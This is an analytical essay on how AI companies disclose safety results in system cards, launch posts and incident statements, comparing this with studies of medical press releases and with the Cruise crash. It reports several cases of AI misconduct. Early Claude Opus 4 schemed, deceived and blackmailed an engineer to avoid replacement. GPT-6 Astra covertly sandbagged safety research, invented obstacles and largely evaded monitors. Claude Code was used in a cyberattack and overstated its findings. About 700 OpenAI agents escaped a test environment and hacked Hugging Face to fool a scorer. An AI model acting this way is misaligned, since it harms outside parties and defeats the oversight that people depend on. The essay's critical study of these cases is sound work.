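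The paper's comparison of scores is harder to dismiss. It found 181 measures for which more than one organisation had published a result, and the results differed by more than 5% for 94 of them. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the researchers applied the same cut-off to small tests as to large ones. Others probably come from different test settings, which readers can't check when nobody has published them. The paper's own figures also differ slightly between its abstract, which gives 101,843 results and ten interviews, and its main text, which gives 101,955 and twelve.

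Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They found a card for 498 and safety-specific information for 376, but they searched largely for keywords, which a company can include without reporting a test. Many of the safety sections contained only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it. More popular models didn't have more thorough cards.

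### Late and missing cards

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, with benchmark results but no model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that it hadn't published a card because the release was experimental, and that one would follow when the model became generally available. By then Google had opened the model to free users of its chatbot.

Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 on 16 April and later expanded it. The version that Reed and colleagues graded is dated 27 June, three months after the public could first use the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments. In August, 60 of them accused the company of breaking a pledge it made at a summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments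 and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Google had a point about experimental releases. A company that changes a model every few weeks would have to keep rewriting a full card, and early results might mislead people about the final version. But people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google could have published a short, provisional card in March with results from the tests it had already run. The lawmakers were mainly complaining about when the public could read the results, while Google's later reply was about whether the tests took place.

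Other companies had similar gaps that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model wasn't at the frontier. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but, as Stanford HAI notes, no technical report. xAI released Grok 4 in July, but its card is dated 20 August.

Cards seem to have become more common since then. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, covers 28 models released between April 2025 and September 2026, including three recent Meta models and xAI's Grok 4.6. The site doesn't claim to list every model, so it can't show how many came out without a card.

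### Testing one version and releasing another

The clearest recent example of a version mismatch involves a popularity score rather than a safety test. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a very high score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta said in a note that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

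McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies could be similarly selective about safety tests. Even a company with no such intent often has to test a model before training is finished in order to have results by launch day. Further training can add abilities or change how often the model refuses, so an early result may be too high or too low. Anthropic disclosed that its expert exercise for Mythos 5.1 had this weakness.

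Refusals can distort a result even when the right version of a model is tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology tests, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two of its sets. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have made both models look much less knowledgeable than they are, so SecureBio corrected the scores for refusals. It also labelled the new model it was testing "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" so that nobody would mistake it for the finished product.

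Some companies do test the final version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its last round of biological safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released model. It also reports that Anthropic hadn't tested the model for chemical risk, so the assessment was still incomplete.

### Verdicts that a reader can't check

OpenAI concluded in the o3 card that the model had not reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. It didn't print the warning scores it had set in advance, so readers could see how o3 had done on each test but not how close it had come to the threshold. Anthropic did somewhat better in the Claude Opus 4 card, where it gave a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain which combination of results would have changed its overall verdict.

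Companies have a reason to avoid a strict formula. The tests are new, and staff may learn halfway through that one of them is too easy or measures the wrong thing. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only that a company indicate publicly, in advance, which results would make it much more worried. The company could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why.

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models solve problems in laboratory experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a format that asks for one correct answer. SecureBio later ran a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had already reached about the highest score it could usefully measure. A reader who saw only the 59% scores would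 naturally infer that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so this wasn't concealment. But if OpenAI had also stated what score would worry it, outsiders could have asked whether such a score was possible in the easy format.

### Which experts?

System cards often compare a model with human experts, because a bare percentage means little to most readers. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some companies have claimed scores "above human average" without making clear which humans they meant. The average could be for students or professors, who may have had ten minutes or a whole day to take the test.

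Google gave no human scores for the chemical and biological tests in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Its chart showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the missing scores from other publications. These showed that Gemini had beaten the human experts on three of the six tests, and had come close enough on the other three that the difference could be chance.

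The researchers disclose that even this corrected comparison has a flaw. On the virology test, Gemini picked one answer per question, while the human experts took the harder format. The same mistake would be easy to make with o3. In SecureBio's study, virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% in the harder format. Comparing that with the 59% in OpenAI's card would suggest that o3 scored nearly three times as high as the virologists, but in the same format it scored twice as high.

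SecureBio notes that it often gives its experts only a subset of the questions. In the virology study, it matched the questions to each person's field, which is sensible because nobody is an expert in every branch of virology. The expert average therefore reflects specialists answering questions close to their own work, while the model has to answer all of them. Beating that average is more impressive than the phrase "above human average" suggests, so leaving the comparison undefined can also understate a danger.

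### Cards that print bad news

Companies sometimes publish unfavourable findings in their system cards. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, test an early version of Claude Opus 4. This version schemed and deceived so often in situations where deception would help it that Apollo advised against releasing it internally or externally. Anthropic included that advice in the model's system card in May 2025.

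Anthropic said that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that the company had since largely fixed this. The explanation is plausible, because many of Apollo's scenarios begin by telling the model to pursue a goal at all costs. But the card didn't include a repeat of Apollo's tests on the finished model, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the fix had worked. Still, Anthropic included Apollo's result when it could easily have argued that a finding about a discarded version didn't belong in the card, and few people would have known the result existed.

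Corrections are another sign that a company expects people to check its work. Anthropic dates the corrections to its Claude Fable 5 card, so anyone who quoted an early chart can check whether the company later changed it. OpenAI sometimes publishes a separate update. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* compared the new model with the one ChatGPT had been using and found no statistically significant difference for most kinds of forbidden content, though gore was an exception.

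OpenAI also warned there that readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores with those in older cards, because it keeps changing its policies, test questions and automatic graders. The warning is useful, but these changes mean that people outside OpenAI can't compare scores across several years of cards to see whether the models are getting safer. They have to rely on the comparisons that OpenAI decides to rerun.

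OpenAI made its most damaging recent disclosure outside a system card. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

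OpenAI disclosed that the gap had grown during its own training and that it hadn't found the exact cause, both of which made the finding look worse. It also gave context in the model's favour. The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks.

The report came out about two months after Astra's release, too late for customers who had relied on the system card to decide whether to use the model. There is no sign that OpenAI had the full result at launch and withheld it. Examples like this and Apollo's advice can't show how often companies publish bad results, because outsiders see only the published ones. But OpenAI also disclosed that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, so readers have reason to be more cautious about any reassuring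 result that depends on those monitors.

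## What changes between the technical document and the headline?

Most people never open a system card. They learn about a finding from a launch post, a chart in a video or a news story, and the people who make these have less space and time. Nobody seems to have systematically measured how AI safety findings change at this step. Medical researchers have done so in their own field by comparing scientific papers with the press releases about them and the news that followed.

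### Medical press releases

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research with the papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. Twenty leading UK universities had issued the releases in 2011. The researchers counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. If a paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer, for example, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" was an exaggeration, and leaving out "might" was a bigger one.

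| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause, from a study that found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people, from work on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

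Each row covers only the releases where that kind of exaggeration was possible. These figures suggest that roughly 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories followed a release with the same kind of exaggeration. The study can't prove that journalists copied the releases, because a confusing paper could mislead a press officer and a journalist separately. But when the release was accurate, the news stories usually were too.

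Scientists share the blame with press officers for exaggerated press releases. They usually help draft the releases and approve them, and in a preliminary survey a surprising number admitted that their own releases were exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues held the scientists mostly responsible, and blamed competition between universities for encouraging them to exaggerate.

Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more news coverage. For each of the three kinds of exaggeration, they were about seven percentage points more likely to be covered, but that difference could be due to chance. The data would also fit a real advantage of 20 points, so the study doesn't rule out that exaggeration helps.

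The problem often starts before the press release. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for "spin" in 70 press releases about medical trials. They defined spin as reporting that emphasizes a treatment's benefits, intentionally or not. For instance, a report of a trial whose main result is not statistically significant might focus on one group of patients who did well.

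Of the 70 papers, 28 had spin in the conclusions of their abstracts. Of those 28, 26 had press releases with spin, compared with 7 of the other 42. Among news stories about 41 of the trials, 21 contained spin, and in 17 of those cases it was already in the abstract.

Yavchitz and colleagues also had assessors judge each treatment from a single document. Those who read only the press release considered 79% of the treatments beneficial, compared with 54% for those who read the full paper. The sample was small, and the two reviewers who looked for spin agreed only moderately about where it was. Still, the study suggests that anyone checking how a finding reaches the public should start with the researchers' own summary, which for an AI model is usually the opening of the system card.

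### A trial of more careful releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better press releases would produce better news. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 releases shortly before publication. For some, chosen at random, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and the rest got only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The offices could refuse any change. The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories.

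The researchers' suggestions for better wording had a small effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had made suggestions and 52% when they hadn't. The main claims and caveats in the news also improved slightly, but chance could explain the difference. One reason is that the groups of press releases ended up much alike, because press offices turned down about four in ten of the suggested caveats and many of the drafts that got no suggestion were already careful.

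Adams and colleagues therefore also compared press releases by their final content. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release's headline did, and 32% of the time if it didn't. A fifth of news stories explained whether the study could show cause and effect if the release did, compared with under 1% if it didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence because it ignores the random assignment, so the careful releases may have differed in other ways.

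Cautious wording did not reduce the news coverage that universities and journals received. About 55% of releases reached the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. The share was 66% for releases that contained an explicit statement about cause and 52% for the rest, although press officers may have taken more care over studies they expected to be popular.

Even so, four out of five stories dropped the statement, so a writer who wants readers to know about a condition should probably put it in the main claim instead of a separate sentence further down. Press offices do seem willing to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that releases overstated causes less often after the 2014 study.

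### The deception chart at the GPT-5 launch

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, it showed a bar chart of how often GPT-5 and the older model o3 had deceived people about coding tasks. The labels gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but FlowingData (2025), a website about charts, pointed out that GPT-5's bar was shorter.

OpenAI's system card gave very different deception rates, 0.17 for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on and 0.47 for o3. OpenAI later corrected the GPT-5 figure in the chart on its website to 16.5%. PC Gamer noticed that this matched the height of the bar in the video, so the bar had been right and its label about three times too high.

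The wrong label on the deception chart made GPT-5 look worse than o3, when it had done much better. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* said the charts from the event made the model seem better than it was. That fits another chart, in which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed staff who "were working late and were very tired", which seems the most likely explanation for the deception chart, since that mistake hurt the company. Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that the original charts stayed in the recording after OpenAI corrected its website.

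OpenAI had made these coding tasks impossible to complete, for example by cutting off network access, to see whether the model would admit it couldn't do them. A viewer who didn't know this might conclude, even from the correct number, that GPT-5 lies about one coding job in six.

Correcting the label also left a broader claim unchanged in the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). There, OpenAI described tests with impossible coding tasks and missing images, and concluded that GPT-5 was "less deceptive than o3 across the board". The system card was more exact. GPT-5 had deceived less with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. In conversations typical of real use, it had more often left out citations despite an instruction to include them, which OpenAI counted as a type of deception. OpenAI noted that there was often nothing relevant to cite.

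Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a clearer exception from an outside test. In one scenario, the model had a goal that it could advance by reporting a false number. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and o3 in 0%. When the instructions pressed the goal strongly, the rates were 21% for GPT-5 and 1% for o3. Across all of Apollo's tests, o3 still had the higher average rate of deception, so OpenAI could fairly have called GPT-5 less deceptive "overall" or "on average".

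The launch post also didn't mention that OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting failure on tasks much like the ones in its tests, including requests about missing images. This helps explain the results. In the test with missing images, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions that outside researchers had designed. There, the rate of correctly declining to answer rose from 44% to 53%. Training is a legitimate way to improve a model's scores, but readers need to know how closely the training resembled the test to judge how far the improvement extends.

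The post also slightly changed how another result was described. OpenAI wrote that it had reduced "rates of deception" in ordinary use from 4.8% to 2.1%. In the system card, these were the shares of responses that an automated monitor had flagged, and the GPT-5 figure came from a "near-final version". On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If it did equally well in real use, its false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rate for GPT-5 would be about 2.0%. The shorter wording therefore probably did little harm, but readers couldn't have known that from the post.

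### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025 by asking it to act as an assistant at a fictional company, according to the system card. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

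Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left the model no other way to improve its odds of survival, so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". When it had more options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to managers.

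Headlines differed in how closely they followed the test result. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) claimed only an ability, which the test had shown. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) sounded like a report of a real event involving a real engineer. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* presented the result as a general habit. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) turned the result into a prediction about the reader.

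The articles were more accurate than their headlines. The summary under Nolan's headline described the test as fictional, and Shibu explained directly below hers that the model had been choosing between blackmail and deactivation. The BBC mentioned the fictional company, the instruction about long-term consequences and the lack of other options, and quoted Anthropic's description of such extreme behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit". People who read past the headline could have formed a reasonable view. Adams and colleagues note that sub-editors usually write headlines, which may explain the difference.

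The BBC's headline had room for the most important condition, that the scenario was fictional. "AI system resorts to blackmail in fictional test" is three words shorter than the headline it ran.

"Rare" and "84%" are compatible because they describe different things. The chance that a model blackmails a customer is the chance that the customer's system puts the model in a situation like this, multiplied by the chance that it then chooses blackmail. Anthropic measured only the chance of choosing blackmail, and found it high. The chance of the situation arising was probably very small in May 2025, but it grows as companies give AI agents access to email and let them work unsupervised, so journalists had good reason to report the result. The mistake was to present 84%, or "will likely", as a forecast for ordinary users.

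Anthropic's launch announcement praised the model's coding and memory, covered safety testing in one general sentence, and didn't mention the blackmail test. Journalists had no short, careful description of the test to copy, so they wrote their own from the system card. Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic researcher, posted on X that "we see blackmail across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given". The BBC and Shibu both quoted this sentence, which also left out the conditions.

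Coverage later became more precise. In June, Anthropic published further research on 16 models and, as Willison noted, emphasized that the problem wasn't unique to its own models. Fortune (2025) then described the original test as "highly engineered" and explained that it left the model with only two real options.

### The speed of an AI-run cyberattack

Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that a group of hackers, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring, had used its coding tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The company published a full technical report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter summary with the same title on its website. The summary differed from the report in three places that affected how alarming the attack sounded.

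| Subject | Full report | Summary | What the summary lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | "thousands of requests", at "multiple operations per second" | "thousands of requests per second" (corrected the next day) | "Thousands" was a total and not a rate |
| AI's share | 80% to 90% of "tactical operations" | 80% to 90% of "the campaign" | The limit to tactical work, which excluded the humans' strategic role |
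| Claude's mistakes | "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" | "occasionally hallucinated credentials" | How often Claude exaggerated its results |

The largest mistake was about speed. If "multiple" means something like five or ten, the summary overstated the speed by a factor of several hundred. Whoever wrote it may simply have joined two phrases from the report. The true rate was still too fast for a person typing, so Anthropic's main argument that the AI was doing most of the work didn't depend on the error.

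The change to AI's share is harder to judge. In the report, Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort, which fits the summary's wording. But effort is a poor measure of importance. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. People had also chosen the targets and built the system that directed Claude. The summary described these human roles elsewhere and put the number of critical decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign, so a patient reader would have understood the limits of the figure.

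The third change, from "frequently" to "occasionally", made Claude sound more reliable as a hacking tool. Claude often exaggerated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its claims carefully. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks in both versions, but "occasionally" makes the obstacle seem smaller.

Anthropic corrected the speed on 14 November and added a dated note to the summary giving the old and new wording. Fortune (2025) used the corrected version. LexisNexis (2025) reported "thousands of requests per second", and presumably others had also copied the sentence before Anthropic fixed it. The other two differences are still in the summary. Some journalists read further, though. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covered security specialists' sceptical reactions and quoted the full report's sentence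 about Claude frequently overstating its findings.

### Do the medical results apply to AI companies?

The espionage story fits the medical research quite well. Anthropic's summary served as the press release, and its errors and simplifications appeared in the news. This happens in both fields mainly because journalists have little time and rely on the shortest official text. Press releases also have a large influence on AI news because few reporters can check a system card of more than 100 pages before deadline.

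Findings may change in a different direction at AI companies than at universities. A university wants attention for almost any finding, so its press office has a reason to make results sound more important. An AI company has the same reason when its model does well, but a reason to play results down when the model behaves badly. Dangerous behaviour can also help promote a model, because one that can run most of a cyberattack is plainly capable. Anthropic argued in the espionage summary that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. This doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated on purpose, and its quick correction of the reported speed suggests that it didn't.

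Yavchitz and colleagues provide some evidence about playing down harm, which is closer to what AI companies might want to do. Only 24 of the 70 releases mentioned the safety of the treatment, only 14 gave any safety figures, and 10 reported the study's limitations. Spin was about as common in releases about trials with commercial funding (45%) as in the others (49%), though with so few releases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result still suggests that people can overstate benefits and neglect risks without a company paying for the research.

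A more serious limitation is that Sumner and colleagues, Yavchitz and colleagues, and Adams and colleagues all started from press releases, so they could measure how a release changed a finding but not which findings never got a release. The blackmail test would have been missing from their samples because Anthropic left it out of the launch announcement. A company that wants less attention for a bad result can publish it deep in a system card and announce something else, and nobody could then accuse it of exaggerating or softening the result.

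That approach has a drawback for the company, as the blackmail coverage showed, because journalists who find the result anyway choose the wording. Anthropic could have included a sentence like this in its launch post: "In a fictional test that left it no other way to avoid replacement, Opus 4 usually attempted blackmail." Some headlines would still have dropped the first half. But in the medical trial, the main claim matched the evidence in about two-thirds of news stories when the press release's main claim did, compared with about two-fifths when it didn't.

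## What do companies say first after an incident?

After an accident, reporters call within hours, and a company may have to answer before its engineers know what happened. It may not have time to get its staff to agree on the wording, as it would for a launch post. Its first statement can be sincere and still prove false by the next morning. By then other people have begun to repeat it, and the company has to decide whether to correct it.

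### The Cruise crash

The best-documented example involves a driverless taxi. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had known and what they had told people. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former workers. Cruise released the firm's report with its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

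| Time on 3 October | Inside Cruise | What outsiders heard or saw |
|---|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Communications staff, unaware of the dragging, draft points for reporters | The points include "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells a chat channel with 77 staff in it that the car seems to have moved with the woman underneath | Nothing new |
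| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 staff, then the senior leaders, discuss the dragging | The leaders keep the original statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff have prepared answers about the dragging | Federal regulators see a faulty video, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Some of the same staff attend | California regulators later say that they never saw the dragging |
| 2:37 p.m. | Engineers have shown the leaders a detailed analysis of the car's movement | Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator leaves it out |
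| 3:30 p.m. | Two of the four staff present have never seen the full video | City officials see it clearly and ask about the dragging |

The first news stories blamed Cruise's car and didn't mention the Nissan, partly because the city's fire department had left it out of its announcement. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first. Its executives spent the night trying to correct the story, and one wrote that "we are drowning".

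When Cruise's senior leaders learned of the dragging, they discussed changing what the company had already said. One participant recalled them concluding that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". The head of communications didn't want to set off another round of news stories, and later argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

Staff therefore kept telling reporters until that afternoon that the car had stopped immediately. They also showed reporters a 21-second video that ended at about the moment of impact. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of the false claim.

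A Forbes reporter heard about the dragging from a local politician and asked Cruise about it on 5 October. Cruise decided not to respond, and Forbes published the allegation the next day. The "complete stop" sentence stayed in Cruise's notes for reporters until 13 October, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this." Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, the day California suspended the company's permit.

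The leaders had planned to show regulators the full video while withholding it from the press, which points to deliberate softening.

### What the regulators saw

Cruise planned to show its regulators the car's 45-second recording and wait for questions. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel they had expected the regulators to understand what happened from the video alone.

Before Cruise met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a company lawyer called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting, the presenter's internet connection kept failing while he showed a video of the incident. At least two people recalled that he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Another lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved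 again. Cruise sent NHTSA the video file less than three hours later, without pointing out that the officials had missed that part.

People still disagree about whether Cruise played the full video at the next meeting, with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Most of the Cruise staff who remembered the video thought they had played all of it, but one agreed with the officials that they hadn't. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. But nobody from Cruise told the department that the car had dragged the woman. Colleagues later recalled hearing that a participant had said "we dodged a bullet", though some of them had heard this second-hand.

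In the afternoon, the video played without interruption for the city's transport, police and fire officials. They asked to see it again and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise confirmed that it was. Cruise could have said this in one sentence at the earlier meetings where the video didn't play properly.

NHTSA asks companies to describe events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's written reports left out the dragging. Cruise had assigned them to a paralegal who didn't know about it. The paralegal sent the draft to two lawyers who did know, but nobody discussed adding it.

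A week later, before filing the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One answered, "Unfortunately no," meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA there were "no updates". Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

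### Did Cruise mean to mislead anyone?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. A company trying to hide the dragging from its regulators would have been unlikely to share the video as Cruise did. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and showed it to city officials, who could easily tell the state. The state department learned about the dragging from another agency.

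This reasoning doesn't excuse what Cruise told reporters. Quinn Emanuel criticized that conduct separately and called it "untrue and inappropriate".

The investigating firm didn't interview any regulators, and some former employees declined to talk. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also the firm's client, and that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's.

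In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept the terms. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to The Verge Today (2024).

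The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's account of a paralegal's misunderstanding and lawyers who misread the rules. A company may accept a prosecutor's wording to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove what any particular employee intended. But Quinn Emanuel had found only that the evidence it had seen so far did not establish intent, which is weaker than finding that there was no intent. The government credited Cruise for its prompt internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

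The fines were small compared with the other consequences. Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, recalled 950 vehicles, lost much of its senior leadership and cut 24% of its staff. The programmer Dan Luu thought much of the behaviour Quinn Emanuel criticized was normal for a technology company. If he is right, other companies will probably make the same mistakes in the first day after a serious accident.

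### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Its agents got out of the test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face attack on the 20th and admitted its involvement on the 21st.

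OpenAI (2026) published its first post quickly and labelled the findings preliminary. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary. On the same day, METR published its own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

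| | OpenAI, 21 July | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and broke in to get the answers | Many agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the automatic scorer; they broke in mainly to learn how it worked |
| Scale | Two models named, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one; no number of agents | About 1,200 agents shared over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
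| Remaining doubt | Preliminary findings, with more details to follow | Some records missing or altered, most of the analysis done by AI, and earlier and later events outside the scope |

In July, OpenAI named two models. That number wasn't false, but it left room for a misunderstanding because one model can run as thousands of separate agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that 700 agents had attacked "instead of one or two". It also reported that the attack lasted six days, which seems to be the period the investigators mostly examined. They found that the attack itself began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents stopped running on the 12th.

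The correction about motive matters more for preventing another attack. Hiding answers better might stop agents from breaking into a company to steal them, but it wouldn't help much if the agents already have the answers. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that most of the agents already had them. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, which it didn't.

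OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It now trains models to stop safely when a task seems impossible. OpenAI still described looking up solutions online as a primary cause, so its account differs somewhat in emphasis from METR's. But in July it had written that "all evidence suggests" the simpler motive, which was too strong a claim for a two-day-old investigation.

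The first post also called the test environment "highly isolated". In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been reaching the internet without permission since late May, and that an internal team had seen some of this at the time. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the agents were sending each other messages. This is the kind of structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA. It allowed OpenAI to describe its precautions sincerely on 21 July, even though some of its staff had already seen them fail.

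Accounts of the July clean-up changed as well. After OpenAI executives gave a talk in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that its security team had rebuilt the affected system after an outage, clearing the messages as a side effect. This later account suggests that OpenAI had interrupted the agents by accident rather than caught them. Fortune may have misunderstood the talk. METR couldn't resolve the difference, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope.

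Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about their doubts. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, though agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They warned that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. They also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted some records.

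OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. Their final report is therefore more reliable than one they could have published after their first visit at the end of July.

Both companies openly revised their accounts. OpenAI put dated updates above its original post. In one, it explained that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted one of these updates with Hugging Face's 23-page report.

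According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected the longer report too, changing the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets involved. It also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers, whom readers of the first version could have blamed, had played no part in OpenAI's test.

### Incidents that came out months later

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. It mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, October).

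The two statements are consistent, since the July comparison was about severity and OpenAI was still searching its records. But someone who stopped following the story in July would have thought the attack on Hugging Face was more unusual than it was.

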